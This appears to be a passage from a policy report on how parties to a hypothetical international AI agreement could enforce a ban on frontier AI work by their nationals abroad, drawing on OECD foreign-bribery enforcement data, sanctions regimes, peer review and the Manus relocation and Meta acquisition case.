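The best figures on how often governments enforce laws on conduct abroad come from the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in February 1999 and requires its parties to punish their citizens and companies for bribing foreign officials. By the end of 2024, its 46 parties had imposed criminal sanctions on at least 752 people and 315 companies, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had imposed another 201 sanctions through administrative and civil proceedings. Thirty parties had imposed at least one sanction, and the other sixteen had reported none.

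Criminal sanctions have averaged about 41 a year, or less than one for each present party. The rate for individuals has slowed from about 30 a year up to 2021 to about 22 a year since.

Enforcement was very uneven across countries. By the end of 2021, Germany accounted for 354 of the 687 people who had received criminal sanctions, and the United States for 155 of the 264 companies (OECD, 2022). Germany's figure includes people whose cases ended when they met a condition, such as a payment to a charity, and some sanctions for related offences, so it overstates the gap with other countries. Courts had also acquitted 147 people and 17 companies.

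The figures show that states can punish foreign bribery, but that about a third of those that promised to do so have never reported punishing anyone. They don't show what share of bribes governments catch, because nobody knows how many bribes companies pay. A country may have no sanctions because its exporters don't pay bribes or because its prosecutors don't pursue them. The totals also don't separate people who paid bribes abroad from executives who approved them at head office, whom a state could punish under its territorial jurisdiction, or count the bribes that the law deterred.

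A would find it harder to convict someone for frontier work than for bribery. Bribing an official is a crime almost everywhere, so the dual criminality requirement is seldom an obstacle, and the official's own government may want to help. N would not want to help A. Suspects would be easier to identify, though, because only a few developers can do frontier work and their names are mostly public, whereas thousands of exporters might pay a bribe.

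Delay can push a case past its limitation period. Bribery cases that ended in 2013 had taken an average of 7.3 years from the last criminal act to the sanction, and the longest on record had taken 15. Italy allowed 15 years to prosecute a person for bribery but only five for a company, and many cases against companies ran out of time, according to the National Law Review. An AI agreement should set a minimum limitation period that applies equally to people and companies.

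Enforcement also depends heavily on a few governments. In 2022 the anti-corruption group Transparency International rated only Switzerland and the United States as active enforcers among the 47 exporters it assessed (*Exporting Corruption 2022*). In 2025 the US Justice Department reviewed its open foreign bribery investigations and dropped about half of them, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under the department's new guidelines, prosecutors are to concentrate on cases that affect American economic and security interests and on more serious misconduct. If the most active party to an AI agreement made a similar change, the agreement would lose much of its force abroad without any change to the treaty.

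### What still deters someone out of reach

A citizen whom A cannot arrest may still have a lot to lose at home. The chief scientist could not visit her parents or go back to a job in A without risking prison, and A could fine her and collect the money from her house or savings there. Dutch prosecutors asked a court to confiscate more than €1 million of van Anraat's profits, and a civil court awarded €25,000 to each of 16 victims, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay Euro 25.000,00 in damages*.

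These threats would deter a senior researcher with children at school in A more than a 25-year-old with no property. They also work best before someone leaves. Afterwards, the risk of prison in A is a reason to stay in N and keep working. A could weaken this effect by promising a much lighter penalty to anyone who resigned within a fixed period and told investigators what the developer was doing. The OECD's 2014 study suggests that companies are more willing to report bribery when it reduces their penalty, and the same may be true of individuals.

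The threat of losing a licence is a further deterrent, but only to people who still want the licence. The vessel owners wanted to keep fishing. If the parties banned all frontier work at home, a researcher would have no right to do it there left to lose. The parties would have to threaten to bar researchers from work that stayed legal, such as jobs with access to large clusters of chips.

The deputy, a citizen of N, has broken none of A's laws. A can still sanction him by freezing whatever he owns in A, refusing him a visa and forbidding its own people to do business with him. A needs neither N's help nor a criminal trial, because these measures apply on its own territory and to its own people. Since 2021, Britain has used asset freezes and travel bans against people involved in serious corruption abroad. CiFAR's *Anti-corruption sanctions in numbers* (2026) reports that Britain added 12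 people to its list in April 2025 and that Switzerland listed 37 Venezuelans in January 2026 under a law on illicit foreign assets. These were among the larger changes to the lists after a few years of very little change.

A researcher who has no money in the parties and no wish to go there can ignore such sanctions. They would matter more if every party adopted the same list, since he would be cut off from jobs and most major conferences. They would matter most if banks in other countries closed his accounts for fear of losing business in A, but those would be secondary sanctions, like the American ones on Iran, which the EU forbids its companies to obey. Sanctions also need less proof than a conviction, so innocent people are more likely to be listed, and the parties would need a quick way to remove them.

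### Whether companies and funds obey more readily

According to the OECD, the number of companies with criminal sanctions rose by 19% between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024, while the number of people rose by 9%. The OECD attributes much of the increase to settlements, in which a company typically pays a fine and promises reforms without a trial. A company with customers, loans and offices in several countries usually wants to end an investigation. Siemens settled with Germany and the United States in parallel in 2008, the first such pair of settlements, according to anticor.world's *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases* (2026).

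But companies that are easier to punish don't necessarily obey the law more. In the 2014 study, at least 60% of the companies that received sanctions had more than 250 employees, and most of them probably had their own lawyers and auditors. Managers had paid or authorised the bribe in 41% of the cases, and the chief executive was involved in another 12%. A compliance department is much less able to stop its own board than a careless employee.

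If the parties published a list of developers, compliance departments could apply an AI ban more easily than a ban on bribery, because a bribe usually looks like an ordinary consulting fee. Funds would probably obey most readily, because they can invest the money elsewhere and their banks and auditors have their own reasons to refuse a forbidden purchase. The low number of reports under the American investment rules leaves some doubt about this.

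Cloud companies would probably come next. They have a great deal to lose in A, but a large rental contract might tempt them to test what counts as a reasonable step. The few researchers a developer most needs would probably be the least obedient, because they might have no comparable work at home, might believe in the project, and could earn enough in N to replace whatever they lost. So it would make sense for A to spend most of its enforcement effort on companies and funds, and to keep criminal investigations for senior staff and recruiters.

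### How parties could check each other

A government could pass the required law and never use it, to protect its own companies. The OPCW's figures on chemical weapons laws would not show this because they don't count investigations. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery, in which the parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention evaluate one another, also examines enforcement. It reviews each country in successive phases, publishes every report, and does not let the country under review veto the findings. If a country makes too little progress, the group can issue a press release or send a mission of senior officials, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. It can also warn investors to take extra care there, according to an OECD presentation.

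The reviews seem to change laws more easily than they produce prosecutions. After its 2013 review, Belgium gave prosecutors more time to bring cases, widened corporate liability and protected whistleblowers. Belga's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery* reports that by the next review the country had convicted only five people since 2013 and punished no company. Boguslawski's *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group praised progress in Latvia but found significant shortcomings in Slovakia's system.

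The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses a stronger form of peer review. It grades a country's laws separately from how well they work in practice, and it publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more closely, which makes business slower and more expensive. Finance ministers find complaints from local banks harder to ignore than a critical report. In an AI agreement, a party with poor results could face extra checks whenever it bought advanced chips.

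Reviewers would have trouble judging results by counting convictions, because a party that had convicted nobody for frontier work abroad might have no citizens doing it. They could check by sampling people who had left frontier laboratories in that country, looking up their new employers in public records, and asking the government what it knew about each person. If the government had never heard of a citizen named on N's papers, its monitoring would probably be weak. Parties could also record every tip they sent each other and how long the recipient took to act on it.

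The reviews would have to be much faster than the OECD's. Belgium's reviews were more than ten years apart, and the OECD published its figures for the end of 2024 in January 2026. Yearly reviews would cost more, but if an agreement covered only a few large laboratories, reviewers would have fewer people to trace than there are exporters who might pay bribes.

This kind of pressure is weakest against the most powerful members. A warning to investors about Slovakia might worry its government, but the United States could drop half of its bribery investigations in a year without facing a comparable threat. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if the United States or China stopped pursuing violations by its citizens abroad. The other parties' best response might be to stop sharing unpublished safety research with that country until it resumed.

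## Changing passport, headquarters or owner to escape a ban

Some people and companies would lawfully leave A's reach. The sample clause binds A's citizens, companies incorporated there, and the investors and fund managers who work there. A citizen can give up her nationality, a company can move its headquarters, and a fund can hand its foreign business to local managers. If they do this before the banned conduct begins, the clause does not cover them, so A has no violation to punish.

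### Giving up citizenship

Several senior people at Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Chinese company that makes machines for chip plants, held American passports when the US persons rule took effect in October 2022. Two of them, vice general manager Ni Tuqiang and engineer Yang Wei, left their posts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. AMEC cited personal reasons and said both would continue to serve the company, but did not name their new positions.

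AMEC's founder and chairman, Gerald Yin, changed his nationality instead. Yicai Global's *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (2025) reports that the company's annual reports list him as American for 2022 and Chinese for 2024. In January 2026 he announced that he would sell 0.046% of AMEC to pay taxes connected with the change, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). His motive is uncertain, since he was about 80 and may have wanted to be Chinese again for reasons other than the ban.

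If Ni and Yang stopped doing technical work, the American rule had some effect on AMEC, even if they kept advising the company. Yin renounced his American citizenship, so the rule no longer covered him as a citizen, and he remained AMEC's chairman.

Most researchers would find changing nationality harder than Yin did. He could return to a nationality he had held before, but A's chief scientist would need N to naturalise her, or giving up A's citizenship would leave her stateless. She would also lose the right to live in A and might owe tax. N could make the change easier by granting her a passport within weeks. Other states might then doubt that she had a genuine link to N, which would weaken N's right to protect her diplomatically but would not make her a citizen of A again.

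### Manus: from Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. Its developer runs it on Western language models and does not train its own, so an agreement on frontier work would probably not cover the company. The case is still relevant because the company changed its headquarters and its owner within a year, and two governments tried to apply their rules to it.

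*Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an article by a Chinese disputes lawyer published by Chambers, gives the chronology of Manus. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, established in April 2022, reportedly built the early version. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., had existed since about 2023, and the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. Manus opened to invited users in March 2025.

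That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and one of its partners joined the board. The US Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the outbound rule covered the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (May 2025). Benchmark was American, so the answer depended on whether Manus counted as Chinese. When Semafor published its report, Manus already had a Singapore company but had not yet moved its headquarters there. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move. The Treasury had not penalised Benchmark by July 2026, when it fined Amidi.

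In July 2025 Manus closed its offices in China and laid off dozens of people. It moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators for approval, according to sources cited in *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. By December the company counted 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. But IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing the New York Times, places its development teams in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. How a rule based on where a company does its research would apply to Manus depends on which account is right.

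On 29 December 2025 Manus announced it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $3 billion. Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it would assess the sale under its rules on export control, technology transfer, data, outbound investment and mergers. In March 2026 regulators summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Five sources told Reuters that the authorities then barred both men from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the ministry said it was not aware of the matter, according to Chambers.

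On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced a decision "to prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project", in Xinhua's wording (*China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The commission ordered the parties to undo the purchase, gave no reasons and left them no right of appeal. Meta replied that the deal had complied with the law, but by mid-June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026).

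Manus's earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, bought it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to a person close to the company cited in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Manus resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September and began hiring a team for the Chinese market later that month, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

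### What each government claimed

The US Treasury questioned an American investor about its own purchase and asserted no power over Manus. China's claim was broader, because neither the buyer nor the company being sold was formally Chinese.

Chambers reconstructs the Chinese argument from the word "project". Research on Manus began in China, and China's Foreign Investment Law covers foreigners who invest there "directly or indirectly". The regulator could therefore treat an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as an indirect investment in a Chinese project. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, also concludes that regulators give more weight to the substance of a business, including its technology, staff and data, than to the location of its holding company. Both accounts are informed guesses, since the decision does not cover the point. The commerce ministry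 listed several other laws in January, but the authorities have announced no finding under any of them.

Reuters noted in April that it was unclear how China could enforce its order against a company in Singapore. China may not have needed to, because two of the founders were in China and Tencent, one of the buyers, is a Chinese company. Singapore did not resist the order. Its government found no breach of local law and said it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a headline in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The result might have been different if Singapore had ordered Manus to stay with Meta, as France ordered Dresser-France to deliver its compressors in 1982.

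The order also came late. Meta had owned Manus for about four months and had already put Manus's technology into some products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Returning the shares to their former owners would not erase what Meta's engineers learned. An AI agreement would do better to require approval before a sale closes. Under the sample clause, the cloud company in A could escape its duties by selling its subsidiary in N. A could require the company to get a licence before selling, and that rule would bind only the seller, which is in A.

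### Splitting a fund and replacing its money

Sequoia China used to be the Chinese business of the American venture firm Sequoia Capital, but now operates separately as HSG. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) uses the new name and reports that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. If it did, an American manager probably could not have joined the buyback under the outbound rule, but a separate Chinese manager could.

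A split of this kind would weaken A's duty on fund managers. The team in N would keep its contacts, experience and perhaps its early investments, but would no longer have a parent in A. A's pension funds could still invest with it unless the look-through rule stopped them. A could also forbid the managers who stayed behind from sharing in the separated team's profits or advising it on deals. This would discourage splits in name only, but would not bring the separated team back under A's law.

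Replacing an owner is easier than replacing a large source of new money. Manus had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by December 2025, and its former shareholders found $2 billion within months of the order. But that money went to Meta and paid for no new research, so the case does not show that a frontier developer could replace billions of dollars in funding for chips as quickly.

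### Counter-rules and whom they would wrongly cover

A can try to tie its duties to something harder to change than a passport or a registered address. The table lists six ways to do so.

| Counter-rule | Does it rest on accepted jurisdiction? | Whom it would wrongly cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cover residents as well as citizens | Yes while they live in A, but the basis weakens once they leave | Foreign students and staff who go home |
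| Cover former citizens for a fixed period | Yes for acts before the change, doubtful for later ones | Emigrants who changed nationality for family reasons |
| Cover know-how that originated in A | Yes when it leaves A, disputed when a foreigner uses it abroad | Engineers who worked out the same method themselves |
| Cover companies that A's nationals, or N's, control | Yes for limits on A's own investors and market, disputed for orders to the company | Firms that emigrants run in friendly countries |
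| Ban people from leaving | Yes, because they are in A, but the right to leave limits it | Travellers with relatives or conferences abroad |
| Disregard a change made to avoid the ban | Only where the underlying rule does | People with several motives |

The smallest way to extend a ban beyond nationals is to cover residents too, as the American outbound investment rule already does. But a resident can usually give up residence more easily than a citizen can give up citizenship.

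Rules about know-how would reach the most people, but they may also lead people to leave earlier. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that since July 2026 China has required approval for the overseas transfer or use of export-controlled technology, services and related data. Duncan Clark, who chairs the consultancy BDA China, concluded from the Manus case that "if you start in China, you stay in China" (IBTimes UK). A founder who believes that has a reason to start somewhere else. Researchers in A might likewise move to N before a laboratory showed them anything on the controlled list.

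It is also hard to tell when a link to the country of origin has become too weak to count. Chambers admits that China's approach draws no clear line in advance. If one engineer from A wrote part of a developer's first training code and N's staff have since rewritten most of it, the developer could reasonably ask whether the code still comes from A.

A test of who controls a company is easier to defend when a state uses it to limit access to its own market. ByteDance, the owner of the video app TikTok, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but a Chinese national founded it and much of its business is in China. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. ByteDance now holds 19.9% of the joint venture that runs the app there. The United States did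 not need to decide whether ByteDance was Chinese for every purpose, because it could restrict access to a market where TikTok had about 170 million users. A could use the same approach to keep a relocated developer's models off its market, though a developer with enough customers elsewhere could accept losing that market.

The Treasury's October 2026 proposal for investors would treat a company as based where its main business activities are, regardless of its formal headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks the aim is to prevent another case like Manus. The test would stop a developer from escaping a ban by changing only its registered address, but it wouldn't stop one that also moved its researchers and machines, which would be a clear case of leakage under an AI agreement.

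Exit bans work only on people who are in the country. If the reports are right, China could stop Xiao and Ji from leaving because they had answered a summons to Beijing. Other founders may now stay away. If A stopped its researchers at the airport, those already in N would likewise have a reason never to visit A.

A purpose test would leave honest emigrants alone, but motive is hard to prove. American tax law used such a test for decades, taxing some former citizens on their American income for ten years if they had given up citizenship to avoid tax. In 2004 Congress replaced the test with thresholds for wealth and past tax bills.

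Xie Xiaoliang's case shows how a purpose test could go wrong. Xie, a biophysical chemist and former Harvard professor known for work on sequencing the DNA of a single cell, also gave up his American nationality to become Chinese, according to South China Morning Post's *Xie Xiaoliang is latest Chinese scientist to give up US citizenship*. He and Yin are both senior scientists with American careers who took Chinese nationality, so a court that inferred motive from those facts could not tell them apart and might be wrong about either. An AI rule should instead use facts that officials can check, such as whether a person had access to listed methods and how soon they joined a listed developer.

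### The chief scientist becomes a citizen of N

Suppose A's ban takes effect in January. In September the chief scientist receives N's citizenship and renounces A's, but she continues to direct the training run. A can still charge her for the eight months in between, because changing citizenship does not erase offences she has already committed. The sample clause does not cover her work from September onwards.

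A could extend the clause to former citizens for three years. N would object more strongly than before, because A would be punishing one of N's own citizens for lawful work on N's territory. Other parties might also hesitate to extradite her for that later work unless the treaty required all of them to recognise the extension. That requirement would not bind N.

The three years would also protect less than they seem to. If methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues give, then after three years the best methods from her last day in A would need about 27 times as much computation as the newest ones. Her knowledge would therefore be out of date if she spent the time on ordinary software. But if she stays at the developer, she keeps learning, and she is as useful to it in the fourth year as in the first.

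The extension would cover some people whom A has little reason to pursue. For example, an engineer might have left A as a student without ever seeing a frontier laboratory, lived in N for fifteen years and become a citizen there a month before the ban. He would commit a crime by joining the developer. A could exempt people like him by limiting the rule to those who had access to listed methods.

A could instead regulate know-how by requiring a licence from anyone, of any nationality, who uses its listed unpublished methods for a foreign developer. This rule would cover the chief scientist despite her new passport, and also her deputy, a citizen of N whom the nationality rules never covered. The strongest charge against either of them would be taking the methods out of A without a licence, but it would hold only if the licensing law was already in force when they left.

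Prosecuting them for using the methods later, in N, would be much harder. A would be claiming authority over a foreigner abroad because of where an idea came from, much as the United States did in 1982 over goods that European companies made under American licences. A would also need to show that the developer's run used A's method and not a similar one that N's researchers had found independently, and the evidence would be in the developer's code, in N.

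A could prepare for both cases by requiring people to sign an undertaking before they got access to listed methods. The undertaking would name the kinds of job that need a licence, say how long the requirement lasts, and fix the sum the signer owes for a breach. It would bind the chief scientist and her deputy because they had agreed to it, whatever their citizenship at the time of the breach. N's courts would probably refuse to enforce it, but A's courts could still collect from any house, pension or unpaid shares the person had left in A.
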